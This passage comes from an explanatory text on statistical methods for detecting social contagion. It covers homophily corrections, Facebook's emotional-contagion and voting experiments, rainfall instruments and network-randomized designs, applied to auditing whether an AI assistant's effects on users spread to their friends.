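Clark calculates B separately for people whose friend was harmed and people whose friend was not, then divides the observed risk ratio by the product of the two. In the loneliness example, R_Y is 40/10 = 4. Lonely people make up 50% of everyone with a friend but 68% of those whose friend was harmed, so R_U for that group is 68/50 = 1.36 and B is 1.25. They make up 44% of those whose friend was not harmed, so R_U is 50/44 = 1.14 and B is 1.10. The product is 1.37, and dividing the observed ratio of 1.31 by it gives 0.96. Because this is below 1, homophily alone could account for the association, which is the correct conclusion here. An observed ratio of 2 would have fallen only to 1.46, so some contagion would have to be present.

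In practice nobody knows these numbers, so the analyst must assume them. Clark's application shows how much the result depends on the assumed values. In September 2008, the US House of Representatives rejected a bank bailout, but passed a revised version four days later after 58 members switched from no to yes. Clark treated members as connected if they had cosponsored bills together. Among those who first voted no, a connection to a colleague who had voted yes was associated with a roughly 15% higher chance of voting yes the second time, after adjustment for party. The lower confidence limit was 4%.

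A hidden trait a quarter as strong as party would cut that limit to 2%, and a trait half as strong would push it below zero. Clark considers both strengths reasonable, so the evidence for contagion is fragile. Clark derived the strengths from the same votes, and acknowledges that the formal theory does not allow this.

In Clark's simulations with a strong hidden trait, the uncorrected test found contagion in 32% of runs that had none. The correction eliminated these false alarms, but the corrected test detected real contagion only 2% of the time, compared with 29% when the trait was moderate. A sensitivity analysis can keep an auditor from reporting a harm that isn't there, but failing to find contagion this way is weak evidence that there is none.

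### Ties that should carry no influence

Another approach is to find a tie that involves the same similarity but no influence. Shalizi and Thomas point to Elwert and Christakis's study of the widowhood effect, the rise in a person's risk of death after their spouse dies. The study compared the effect on men of a current wife's death with that of an ex-wife's death. A man presumably resembles both women he chose to marry, but an ex-wife's death should affect him much less, if at all. Any association between his risk of death and his ex-wife's death then measures homophily, and any additional association with his current wife's death is presumably influence. *Regression-based Negative Control of Homophily* develops statistical methods based on a similar idea and applies them to obesity in the Framingham data.

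Comparing current friends with former friends isolates influence only if both groups would be equally similar without it. *The “Unfriending” Problem* (Noel and Nyhan, 2010) shows with simulations of the Framingham model that similarity can distort estimates of influence by affecting which friendships last, as well as which ones form. If unlike friends tend to drift apart, former friends will be less alike than current ones even without influence. Subtracting the association between former friends would then remove too little, and the remainder would be mistaken for influence.

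Shalizi and Thomas also suggest ignoring ties altogether, which avoids conditioning on the collider. A researcher would split the network in half at random, use one half's past behaviour to predict the other half's present behaviour, and average the results over many splits. They offer this as a possibility rather than a recommendation, because the test would have very little power to detect contagion. It would also fail if a hidden trait in one person directly affected another person without first showing up in recorded behaviour.

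### Checking the estimates against an experiment

This shows that the bias can exist, but not that it is large in practice. To measure the bias, *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) used a Facebook experiment as a benchmark. For a small random share of pairs of users and web links, Facebook withheld the news feed stories showing that a friend had shared the link. Comparing these pairs with pairs whose stories appeared gives the true effect of seeing a friend share a link. The experiment covered 215 million observations.

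The researchers then tested whether statistical adjustment could recover the true effect without the randomized control group. They replaced that group with 660 million observations of users who had not seen a friend share the link. For each user, they estimated the probability of seeing a friend share a given link, known as a propensity score, and compared exposed and unexposed users with similar scores.

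Without adjustment for users' characteristics, the estimate overstated the effect by more than 300%. In the preprint's figures, exposure made users 6.8 times as likely to share a link, but the unadjusted comparison put it at 28.5 times. People whose friends share articles from a newspaper often read that newspaper themselves, and would have shared some of the articles anyway. Adjusting for age and gender removed little of this bias. Adding one measure of past behaviour, how often the user had shared links from the same website in the previous six months, removed 91% of it. Adjusting for more than 3,700 past behaviours removed over 97%, which left an estimate statistically indistinguishable from the experiment's.

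This is the best evidence that observational studies of influence can succeed, and it somewhat weakens Shalizi and Thomas's argument. A hidden trait causes little bias if recorded behaviour reveals nearly all of it. But link sharing is an unusually favourable case. Facebook had an exact record of what users saw and shared, and sharing one link from a site is much like sharing another from the same site. For the least popular fifth of websites, where there was little data on past sharing, every method of adjustment left a similarly large bias.

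Moods and beliefs are more like those unpopular websites. A platform doesn't observe them directly, and someone who comes to believe a new conspiracy theory has no history of believing it. Eckles and Bakshy warn against extending their result to obesity, which develops over years through many behaviours. Errors also matter more when the effect is small. Their best estimate was still nearly 10% too high, which matters little when the true ratio is 6.8 but would be larger than the effect itself if a friend's low mood raised a person's risk by 5%.

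Other benchmarks are less encouraging. *Estimating Peer Effects in Networks with Peer Encouragement Designs* (Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy, 2016) used a separate Facebook experiment and found that observational estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) examined four Twitter features that users could switch off, including the algorithmic feed. It compared users who kept each feature with users who opted out, adjusted for plausible differences between them, and checked the estimates against randomized tests on millions of users. Every method did poorly for all four features, and the estimates for three had the wrong sign.

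That study measured how features affected the people who used them, not how friends influenced each other. But an auditor of an AI assistant would face a similar problem, because people choose whether to use one. Milli and colleagues see a catch-22 in adjusting for this choice, since platforms offer choices partly because they cannot model what users want, and a successful adjustment depends on modelling exactly that.

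### Friends who adopt an assistant together

Suppose an AI company's logs show that when one user starts confiding in its assistant late at night, friends who also use the assistant are 31% more likely to do so the following month. This could happen even if dependence isn't spreading between friends. They may have met in an online group for lonely people, heard about the assistant there and signed up in the same week. The loneliness they shared before using the assistant could then account for the full 31%. If so, helping one of them cut back would not help the other.

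The logs are poorly suited to ruling this out because they usually begin when a person adopts the assistant, so they lack the earlier behaviour that was used to correct the estimates for link sharing. A common cause can also look like contagion. If the company releases a more flattering model and one friend tries it a week before the other, the second friend's change will follow the first's even if they never discussed it.

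Adjusting for more of the past can instead lead an auditor to underestimate influence. If two friends have been influencing each other for months, their moods last month already reflect some of that influence, so controlling for those moods removes part of the effect the auditor wants to measure.

An auditor can also mistake harm that spread between friends for a sign that some groups are more vulnerable. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which people with the same trait tended to be connected, assigned each person one of two choices at random, and then let people copy their neighbours. The trait had no effect on anyone's choice, but one choice became more common in each cluster, so the trait appeared to predict it. In one run, the association was statistically significant in one direction and later in the other. If an assistant's logs show more harm among users of a certain age or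 background, those users may be more susceptible, or the harm may have started with a few of them and spread among their friends.

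## Testing whether moods spread on Facebook

A company that runs a social network can rule out homophily by randomly changing what people see of their friends. Facebook did this to 689,003 users for a week in January 2012 to test whether moods spread between friends. One researcher at Facebook and two at Cornell University reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014).

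### A week of missing posts

Facebook's News Feed showed each user a selection of friends' posts. In one experiment, Facebook hid some of the posts that contained a positive word, and in a parallel experiment, some that contained a negative word. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), software that checks text against fixed word lists, classified the posts. Each time the feed loaded, each emotional post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user's ID number. A hidden post could appear the next time the feed loaded, and it stayed visible on the friend's own page.

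Positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in 22.4%, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts removed about twice as many posts as hiding a tenth of the negative ones. Each experiment therefore had its own control group, for whom Facebook hid a similar proportion of posts regardless of emotional content.

The outcome was the percentage of positive and negative words in users' own status updates, again counted with LIWC. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted at least once that week. The table compares each treated group with its control, and d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary.

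| Posts that Facebook hid | Positive words | Negative words | Total words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d ≈ 0.01) | −3.3% |
| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) | −0.3% |

The paper prints d = 0.001 for the rise in negative words, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.01.

The largest of these effects amounts to one fewer positive word per thousand. In the blog post *In defense of Facebook*, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni called the effects tiny, given that Facebook had removed much of the emotional content from some feeds. Kramer and colleagues had already written that even an effect size of d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013. But the number of expressions doesn't show whether anyone was worse off.

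### Whether people felt differently

The experiment changed the feeds of randomly chosen people, so the change must have affected what they wrote, but it is much less clear that it affected how they felt.

In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) compared young adults' Facebook posts with repeated reports of how they felt. The number of emotion words neither predicted people's feelings nor followed from them. Human judges' ratings of the same posts did predict the feelings, so the posts contained information that the word counts missed. In simulations with larger samples, word counts became significantly related to feelings, but in three of six models the relationship ran in the wrong direction, so a very large sample does not protect against this problem.

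Other studies give the measure only slightly more support. *Emotional States vs. Emotional Words in Social Media* (2015) reports correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 between word use and measured emotion among 515 Facebook users and 448 Twitter users. In *The Language of Well-Being*, 185 students wore audio recorders and reported their emotions four times a day for a week. LIWC scores for their speech were not significantly associated with the emotions they reported. What people post also depends on who will read it. Facebook researchers found in *Once more with feeling* that people with larger and more varied friend networks share fewer emotions.

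A randomized experiment can still be useful with a poor measure of mood, because random errors average out over 155,000 people. The effect on mood could even be larger than the measured effect on words. If the feed changed people's words only by changing their moods, and mood and word use have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, then a shift of 0.02 standard deviations in words implies a shift of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in mood. But if people were only picking up their friends' vocabulary, the effect on mood could be zero, and we can't tell from the experiment which happened.

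Kramer and colleagues argued that copying couldn't be the whole explanation, because hiding positive posts also made people use more negative words. Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, pointed out that hiding positive posts raises the share of negative posts in the feed, so someone who simply copied the feed's tone would also write more negative words. If Facebook hid half of the positive posts, and no post counted as both positive and negative, the negative share would rise from 22.4% to about 29%. Some posts did count as both, which would weaken or even reverse this increase, but Kramer told Panger that the number of such posts was unknown.

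Kramer and colleagues also argued that people weren't just reacting to the news in the posts, because bad news usually provokes a stronger reaction than good news, yet the two main effects were about equal. But positive posts were twice as common, so if Facebook hid the same fraction of each kind, each hidden negative post had roughly twice the effect of each hidden positive one.

People may also have censored themselves. A user whose friends seem to be having a bad week might tactfully not post about her promotion, even though she is just as pleased about it. The fall in total words is consistent with this, but it could also have happened because a duller feed gave people less to respond to. The analysis leaves out anyone who stopped posting altogether.

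### One step and one week

Kramer and colleagues measured whether friends' posts affected a user's own posts, but not whether those posts then affected the people who read them. Facebook had also assigned users to groups individually, so any further spread would have tended to reach both groups and cancel out when they were compared.

The paper also doesn't report whether the effect lasted beyond the week. The closest later test is the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, who asked people about their feelings instead of counting words. Anger rose when they added hostile political posts to the feed. When they moved such posts down the feed, anger fell by 5.05 points out of 100 and sadness by 3.68. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt, and none of the effects on emotion was significant in the survey afterwards. This is better evidence than the Facebook experiment that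 a feed can alter feelings, at least while people are looking at it, but it isn't a replication because it tested hostile political posts rather than emotional posts in general.

Another follow-up, *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015), observed Twitter users without manipulating anyone. Ferrara and Yang reconstructed what 3,800 users could have seen in the hour before each of their tweets. Before a negative tweet, 21.6% of the tweets from accounts they followed were negative, compared with 17.3% in a baseline drawn at random from everyone's pooled tweets. Like the shuffled networks in the Framingham studies, this baseline removes every source of resemblance, not only influence, so the comparison can't isolate influence. Ferrara and Yang acknowledge that homophily may affect the size of their result.

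### Using rain as an instrument

In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) tried to measure how a person's mood affects all of their friends, without altering anyone's feed. Their team included Kramer, Christakis and Fowler. They needed something that would change some people's moods at random, and chose rain. Their data covered English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 largest US cities on 1,180 days between 2009 and 2012.

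A rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative posts by 1.16%. Rain in friends' cities could work as an instrument only if it affected the emotional tone of a person's posts solely through the tone of the friends' posts. If it rains in Seattle but not in Phoenix, and people in Phoenix with friends in Seattle start posting more negatively, the rain must have affected them indirectly, and their friends' posts are an obvious route.

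The calculation has two stages. The first predicts the average tone of friends' posts, Y, from the rain in the friends' cities. The second uses only that predicted part, Ŷ, to explain the average tone y of posts in city g on day t:

y = day effect + city effect + β × local rain + γŶ + noise

The day effect accounts for national events such as holidays, and the city effect for lasting differences between places. γ, the estimate of contagion, is essentially the change in people's positive posts divided by the change in their friends'. If rain cuts friends' positive posts by 12 per thousand, and people in the dry city whose friends all had rain write 21 fewer per thousand, γ is 21/12 = 1.75.

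Coviello and colleagues estimated that each additional positive post led to 1.75 more positive posts among the person's friends (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.99), and that each additional negative post led to 1.29 more negative posts (1.19 to 1.38). They base their claim that rain alters the emotional expression of one to two other people for every person it affects directly on these estimates.

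### Other ways for rain to reach a dry city

Rain often falls on neighbouring cities at once, so the main analysis used only days when the person's own city was dry. In a placebo test, future rain in friends' cities did not appear to affect posts today. Controlling for posts about the weather barely changed the estimates, so people weren't merely joining a conversation about rain.

These checks are useful, but a dry city can still be overcast because of a storm in a nearby one. The storm may also delay flights or postpone a game that people in both cities wanted to watch, and friends can complain by phone rather than on Facebook. The title of another paper, *Adverse weather amplifies social media activity*, points to a subtler problem. If people post more when the weather is bad, their friends' feeds change in quantity as well as tone. A reaction to the number of posts would still be social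 influence, but not necessarily the spread of a mood.

Rain has such a weak effect on posts that even a small influence through other routes can distort the estimate of contagion. Suppose that rain in friends' cities lowered positive posts in dry cities by 0.5% through some route other than the friends' posts. The method would divide that 0.5% by rain's 1.19% effect on posts and add 0.42 to the estimate.

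Researchers have become more sceptical of weather instruments in general. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather, each a possible alternative route from weather to the outcome being studied. Many were strong enough to overturn published results. *Spurious Weather Effects* shows that because nearby places share both rainfall and trends, standard tests can find a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of cases. *Assessing Sensitivity to IV Exclusion and Exogeneity without First Stage Monotonicity* (Diegert, Masten and Poirier, 2026) re-examined a study that used weather on a film's opening weekend to estimate whether cinema-goers influence one another. It found a positive effect under the usual assumptions, but relatively small departures from them made that conclusion unsafe. None of this proves that the Facebook estimate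 is wrong, but it is a good reason not to take the narrow confidence intervals at face value, since they account for chance but not for weather affecting the results by another route.

### A tiny effect and a multiplier above one

The multiplier seems large compared with the effect in an experiment where people changed one word in a thousand, partly because it adds up effects on many people. If a user has 200 friends, 1.75 extra posts among them is less than one hundredth of a post each. The rain's initial effect is also small. Coviello and colleagues estimate that a rainy day in New York produces about 1,500 extra negative posts in the city and 700 among friends elsewhere. The second number is lower because it leaves out friends within New York, whom the method can't assess.

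But the effects of friends' posts should also add up for the person who receives them. An extra post from each of 200 friends should have 200 times the effect of one, or 1.75 extra posts. Someone in a dry city whose friends all had rain would then cut their positive posts by about 2.1% (1.75 × 1.19%). That is larger than the direct effect of rain, which seems implausible.

The Facebook experiment allows a rough check, because it changed what users saw from all their friends at once. Hiding half of the positive posts would lower their share of the feed from 46.8% to about 30.5%, again assuming that no post counted as both positive and negative. With a multiplier of 1.75, the share of a user's own posts that were positive should then fall by about 28 percentage points, more than half of its usual level. Kramer and colleagues found that the share of positive words fell by only 2 or 3% of its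 usual level. Even if Facebook had hidden just 10% of the positive posts, the lowest rate it used, the predicted fall would be about 10% of the usual level.

The comparison is crude because one study counted posts and the other counted words, hidden posts could reappear, and friends in the rainfall study could also influence each other by phone. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the rainfall estimate includes influence from outside the feed, or something that isn't influence at all. An auditor shouldn't multiply an AI system's effect on its users by a figure from the rainfall study. Repeating the multiplication for friends of friends would be worse, since 1.75 becomes 3.1 at the second step and 5.4 at the third, which would imply that the effect of one rainy day keeps growing as it spreads.

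### The dispute over consent

The Facebook paper reported a small effect but caused a large outcry when it appeared in June 2014. According to *Emotional Contagion*, a section of Matthew Salganik's book *Bit by Bit*, critics mainly objected that participants had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics of the study. Kramer and colleagues had written that accepting Facebook's data policy constituted informed consent. The Pew Research Center reported that Kramer later apologized for how the paper had described the research.

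The journal, PNAS, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* by its editor-in-chief, Verma, but did not retract the paper. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the experiment fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US policy that protects research subjects, although PNAS requires its authors to do so. Verma defended the decision to publish, but was concerned that Facebook's data collection may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

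Asking participants for consent would not have resolved every ethical problem, because if moods do spread, an experiment that worsens someone's mood may also affect friends who never agreed to take part. The rainfall study raised fewer difficulties because the researchers only observed what people posted. Their university's ethics board waived the consent requirement.

Some ethicists thought the press had exaggerated the danger and warned that the attacks could discourage research, as *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* recounts. Salganik reports a related fear that companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them. The dispute may also have helped prompt Facebook to set up its later process for reviewing research.

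Researchers outside the companies have since found ways to run feed experiments with consent. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to one of them, the kind of browser extension that Piccardi and colleagues used. However, these experiments have much smaller samples. Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 participants, whereas a simple two-group comparison needs about 78,000 to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.02. Researchers can detect subtler changes by asking participants about their feelings repeatedly instead of once, but data from volunteers' browsers still don't show what happens to their friends.

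*Outer Limits* (2026) describes a tool that alters posts and comments inside the Reddit interface and keeps participants' interactions from reaching the real community. This better protects people who never agreed to the experiment, but it also blocks the spread that an auditor of contagion would need to measure.

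## Experiments that change what a person's friends do

Kramer and colleagues changed which posts people saw from their friends, but not what the friends did. An AI system that harms people through their friends does so by changing the friends, so an auditor needs experiments that change them too. Eckles (2015), in *Statistical and causal inference in social networks*, separates three questions that such experiments might answer, and that can have very different answers: how a friend's behaviour affects you, how treating a friend affects you, and what would happen if everyone received the treatment.

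### Three ways to intervene

Researchers can block or show a signal from a friend, as Facebook did when it withheld stories about links that friends had shared. Aral and Walker randomly chose which of a Facebook app user's friends received the app's notifications. Taylor and Eckles (2017), in *Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks*, describe such treatments as acting on the tie between two people rather than on either person. Comparing people who were shown the signal with people for whom it was blocked gives its effect on those who would normally have received it. This misses anything the friend passes on by other means, such as mentioning a shared article at lunch. The design is also impractical for signals that people always receive, such as comments on their own posts.

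In a peer encouragement design, researchers nudge the friends of randomly chosen people towards some behaviour, then measure the people themselves. This can show how the friends' behaviour affects a person, provided that the nudge affects that person only through the friends' behaviour.

Researchers can also treat some members of a group and measure the rest, a design economists call a partial-population experiment. Nickerson did this in two-person households by urging one member to vote and checking whether the other voted too. This design estimates a spillover effect, which includes every way that treating one person affects the other's outcome. The design needs fewer assumptions than peer encouragement because researchers don't have to know what the treated person did differently.

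### Making it easier to comment

Eckles and colleagues used peer encouragement to find out whether receiving more comments and likes makes people more active on Facebook. Comparing people who receive many comments with people who receive few would be misleading, because sociable people both post more and receive more comments. The researchers also couldn't order anyone's friends to comment. But Facebook routinely tests small changes to its interface, so they used a three-week test from autumn 2012 that made commenting slightly easier.

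The researchers measured 48.9 million people. Facebook randomly assigned each of them a layout that determined how their posts looked in their friends' feeds. The comment box was already open under some people's posts, while friends had to click to open it under others'. Facebook also independently assigned whether each person's posts displayed the existing comments or only a count of them. A user might therefore see an open box under Ana's post and a closed one under Ben's.

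The layout served as an instrument. People were randomly assigned to different versions, which raised the feedback they received by between 0.2% and 1.3%. As in the rainfall study, the effect is the change in people's behaviour divided by the change in what reached them. For example, if a layout raises feedback by 1% and the person's own posting by 0.07%, then 10% more feedback should produce 0.7% more posts, which was the study's estimate. Receiving 10% more feedback also led people to give others 1.1% more likes and 1.1% more comments. Replies rose much more, with people commenting 9.6% more on their own posts.

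This calculation assumes that the layout affects a person only through the amount of feedback they receive. That is unusually plausible here, because people don't normally see how their own posts look in someone else's feed. Eckles and colleagues contrast this with a study by Duflo and Saez, who encouraged employees to attend a retirement benefits fair and measured the effect on their colleagues. An employee who skipped the fair might still have talked about pensions, so the effect need not have come from attendance. The Facebook design may also violate the assumption, because an open comment box may bring quicker or more casual comments as well as more of them.

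The researchers then estimated the same effects without using the random assignment, by comparing people who received different amounts of feedback and adjusting for past activity. For posting and for feedback to others, these observational estimates were 317% to 498% too large, or about four to six times the experimental ones. For replies, they were too small, by 36% for comments and 68% for likes. An auditor who cannot run an experiment therefore cannot assume that an observational estimate is an upper bound on the true effect.

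Some of the gap may come from the two methods averaging over different sets of comments, rather than from bias. The experiment measures the effect of comments that appear only because a box is open, whereas the observational comparison covers all comments, including those a close friend would have written anyway. Eckles and colleagues argue that the narrower quantity is often the useful one, since a company choosing between layouts gains or loses only the comments that depend on the layout. But an auditor couldn't use it to determine what would happen if feedback disappeared altogether.

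### A message to 61 million voters

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes the best-known experiment on spillovers between friends. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. Another 611,000 people saw the message without the pictures, and a control group of 613,000 saw no message.

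The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than in the control group (standard error 0.17). The message without pictures had no measurable effect.

The study measured the effect on friends by comparing people whose friends had seen the message with people whose friends were in the control group. Each close friend who received the message raised a person's chance of voting by 0.224 percentage points. Multiplying by the number of close friends gave 1.8 points per person, which implies about eight close friends each, although the paper gives an average of about ten across all users. The matched users came from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so scaling up to the whole country gives nearly 16 million people. Applying the direct effect of 0.39 points to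 them gives about 60,000 extra votes, and applying the 1.8-point effect through close friends gives about 280,000.

Bond and colleagues checked the second figure against chance by keeping the network and everyone's votes fixed, reshuffling who had received the message and recalculating the effect many times. In 95% of the shuffles the result was between −0.181 and 0.174, so 0.224 is unlikely to be due to chance. This range doesn't show how large the effect might be, but if the real estimate is about as noisy as the shuffled ones, the effect of each close friend could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.40 points, or very roughly 60,000 to 500,000 votes. The direct effect is just as uncertain, at about 10,000 to 110,000 votes. The paper's statement that close friends had about four times as much influence as the message is based on these two imprecise estimates.

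The multiplication is a further weakness. Since 98% of users saw the message with pictures and only 1% saw nothing, about nine in ten people with ten close friends had no close friends in the control group, and practically nobody had all ten there. Most of the evidence therefore comes from comparing people whose ten close friends all saw a message with people for whom nine did, but the total requires a comparison of ten with none. Multiplying is reasonable if each friend's message adds the same small amount, as in what Eckles calls simple contagion. The total could be badly wrong if people act only once enough of their friends have.

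It is also doubtful that the effect worked only through friends' voting. The message got 0.39% of its recipients to vote, and each recipient raised a close friend's chance of voting by 0.224%. If voting had been the only route, every additional voter would have had to bring along more than half of their close friends. Either the estimate is too high or the message also reached people in other ways, for instance when friends clicked "I Voted" (about 20% did) or talked about it. Such routes would be a serious problem for a study that used the message as an instrument for friends' voting, but not for one that measured the message's spillover effect, which includes all of them.

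### Close friends and the 2012 replication

Bond and colleagues counted a friendship as close if it was in the top fifth for interaction on Facebook. A separate survey suggested that these friendships were the most likely to be close in real life. The researchers found no evidence that a person's other friends, about 139 on average, affected turnout, although those friends did slightly affect whether people clicked "I Voted". They call their cut-off arbitrary, but an effect on turnout appears in their data at that same point, so if they chose it after seeing the data, their estimate of close friends' effect is probably too high. Other friends could still have affected turnout, because an effect of 0.002 points from each would be very hard to detect but would add up to 0.28 points across 139 friends.

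*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, but tested the banner at the top of the page separately from feed stories about friends who had voted.

| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a person's own treatment on turnout | 0.39 points | 0.24 points |
| Effect of each close friend's message or banner | 0.22 points | 0.10 points |
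| Friendships counted as close | Top 20% by interaction | Top 10% by interaction |
| Extra votes from the treatment itself | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Extra votes through close friends | 282,000 | 180,000 |

The 2012 spillover is smaller but estimated more precisely, since 99% of the shuffled results lay between −0.09 and 0.07. It came from the banner, as assigning a close friend to see the feed stories had almost no effect on a person's turnout. The replication makes it hard to dismiss the earlier spillover as luck. The total is still almost as uncertain, because 98% of users were again in the banner group and Jones and colleagues calculated it with the same multiplication.

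Facebook sent phone notifications to some people in the banner group, which prompted some of them to log in when they otherwise wouldn't have. The people who logged in were therefore no longer comparable between the groups, and even differed in age. To avoid this problem, the researchers analysed everyone they could match to voting records, whether or not they had logged in. An auditor should likewise compare everyone assigned to each version of an assistant, since a safer version may change who keeps using it.

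### Giving a person's friends a safer assistant

Urging people to vote is harmless, but an auditor can't ethically encourage someone's friends to spread conspiracy theories. Taylor and Eckles warn that treatments with network effects can hurt people outside the treated group. An auditor can instead randomize a reduction in harm, for example by giving some people's contacts a safer version of an assistant a few weeks before everyone else. The result may understate the original harm if the effect doesn't reverse when its cause is removed (hysteresis). A man whose friend talked him into a conspiracy theory may still believe it after the friend's chatbot improves.

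Suppose an auditor is concerned that a flattering assistant hardens its users' grievances, which they then pass on. The auditor samples people and identifies the contacts they talk to, which a list of followers may not show. For each person, the auditor randomly decides whether all of their contacts who use the assistant get a less flattering version or keep the current one. The person's own access stays the same, and they may not have an account. Some weeks later, the auditor surveys everyone in the sample about their anger or beliefs. The difference between the two groups' answers is the spillover effect of changing the contacts' version.

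The auditor has to use a single coin toss for all of a person's contacts. With a separate toss for each contact, someone with ten contacts would have only about a one in a thousand chance of all ten getting the safer version.

*Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019) reports that LinkedIn has used this design dozens of times a year. Studying about 200,000 people meant assigning versions to 10 million. The people under study share contacts, so LinkedIn places each contact in only one person's group. If a quarter of a person's contacts belong to someone else's group, and half of those get the new version anyway, then 87.5% of the person's contacts have it when their own group is assigned the new version, and 12.5% when it is assigned the old one. The experiment would then measure an effect proportional to the share of contacts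 with the new version at three-quarters of its true size. *Ego Group Partition* (2024) adds that the design has limited statistical power, because the analysis uses only the person at the centre of each group.

An assistant that drafts messages would allow a finer test, modelled on Facebook's comment box. The same user could get calmer drafts when writing to Ana and the current kind when writing to Ben. If this cut the hostile messages Ana receives from ten a week to eight, and her anger fell by 1 point, the auditor could estimate that each hostile message adds half a point. But if using the calmer drafts also makes the user kinder to Ana on the phone, that estimate is too high. The 1-point fall is still a sound estimate of the calmer drafts' overall effect on her anger.

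*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* comes closest to a working example. The researchers took 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hate and randomly assigned them to a control group or to a group eligible for short videos asking people to stop posting it. They also tracked 400 accounts outside the experiment and calculated the share of each account's usual reposters who were in the video group. Each extra percentage point in that share was associated with 2.9% fewer reposts of the account's hateful posts by participants and 2.1% fewer by people outside the experiment, though the second result was not quite statistically significant.

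These effects are surprisingly large. People assigned to the videos made 2.6% fewer hateful reposts overall. Moving 1% of an audience into that group should therefore by itself remove about 0.03% of such reposts, roughly a hundredth of the estimated effect. The researchers suggest that X's ranking made small accounts less visible once fewer people reposted them. That could multiply the effect, but a hundredfold increase is a lot to attribute to ranking, and 400 accounts is not a large sample. Auditors could copy the design without relying on the size of the result.

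### Who and what the estimate leaves out

The safer version may affect people through friendships the auditor hasn't recorded. *Sensitivity analysis for contamination in egocentric-network randomized trials with interference* (2026) considers trials that recruit people together with some of their friends and treat each group as separate, even though the full network connects them. A person in the control group may then have an unrecorded friend whose assistant is now safer, which will usually make the spillover look smaller than it is. Researchers often drop people with such connections, but *A Representative Sampling Method for Peer Encouragement Designs in Network Experiments* points out that the remaining sample can be unrepresentative and too small. It proposes selecting people from the start who are far enough apart in the network.

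People with many friends can also distort the average. If an auditor treats 1,000 random users and then surveys their friends, someone with 100 friends is about ten times as likely to be surveyed as someone with ten. An auditor who knows how many friends each person has can correct for this by weighting the answers. A simple version of LinkedIn's procedure, which chooses separate groups one after another, underrepresents well-connected people among those under study, because they tend to enter early as somebody's contact and then can't be chosen. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore sampled people in proportion to how common their number of connections was.

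When the safer version is optional, using the offer as an instrument reveals only the effect of contacts who switch because of the offer, and they may not be the ones who do the most damage. In the Nigerian trial, the videos reduced hateful posts by 3.2% among users whose earlier posts were less hateful than the median, but had no significant effect on the rest. The effect is also harder to estimate when a person has several contacts, because any of them might have caused the change. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) handles this by assuming that nobody gets the treatment without the offer. An auditor who controls access to the safer version can ensure this.

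Even a perfect estimate of how a person's contacts affect them doesn't give the global treatment effect. Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025), in *Experimenting with Networks*, use a model in which each person's behaviour responds to that of their friends, who respond to their own friends, and so on. Suppose that a new feed directly adds 4 points to its user's anger, that everyone has ten friends, and that each friend passes on 5% of any change in their own anger. Giving the feed to one person and all ten friends raises that person's anger by about 6 points, 4 directly and 2 through the friends. If everyone has the feed, the friends become angrier still, because their friends also have it. Each person's anger then rises by Y points, where Y = 4 + 10 × 0.05 × Y, so Y is 8.

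LinkedIn's method assumes that friends of friends have no effect, so in this example it would miss a quarter of the total effect. Including friends of friends in the treatment would recover some of what is missed, but the number of people involved grows quickly, and the groups soon overlap. Researchers who want to measure the whole effect usually assign entire communities to one version or the other.

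## Experiments that randomize whole groups of connected people

Assigning whole communities to the same version of a feed lets researchers estimate what would happen if everyone had the new version, but it makes the estimate much less precise. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how strongly people respond to one another.

### What an ordinary A/B test leaves out

Let Yᵢ be the change in person i's anger compared with a world in which nobody has the new feed, and let zᵢ be 1 if the person has it and 0 if not:

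Yᵢ = τzᵢ + β × (average Y among i's friends)

Here τ is the direct effect, and β is the fraction of a change in their friends' average anger that people adopt. Suppose τ is 1 point and β is 0.5. If everyone gets the new feed, everyone's anger rises by the same amount Y, so Y = τ + βY. Solving for Y gives τ/(1 − β), or 2 points. The rise builds up in rounds: 1 point from the feed, half a point because everyone's friends are now 1 point angrier, a quarter of a point because those friends are now another half point angrier, and so on.

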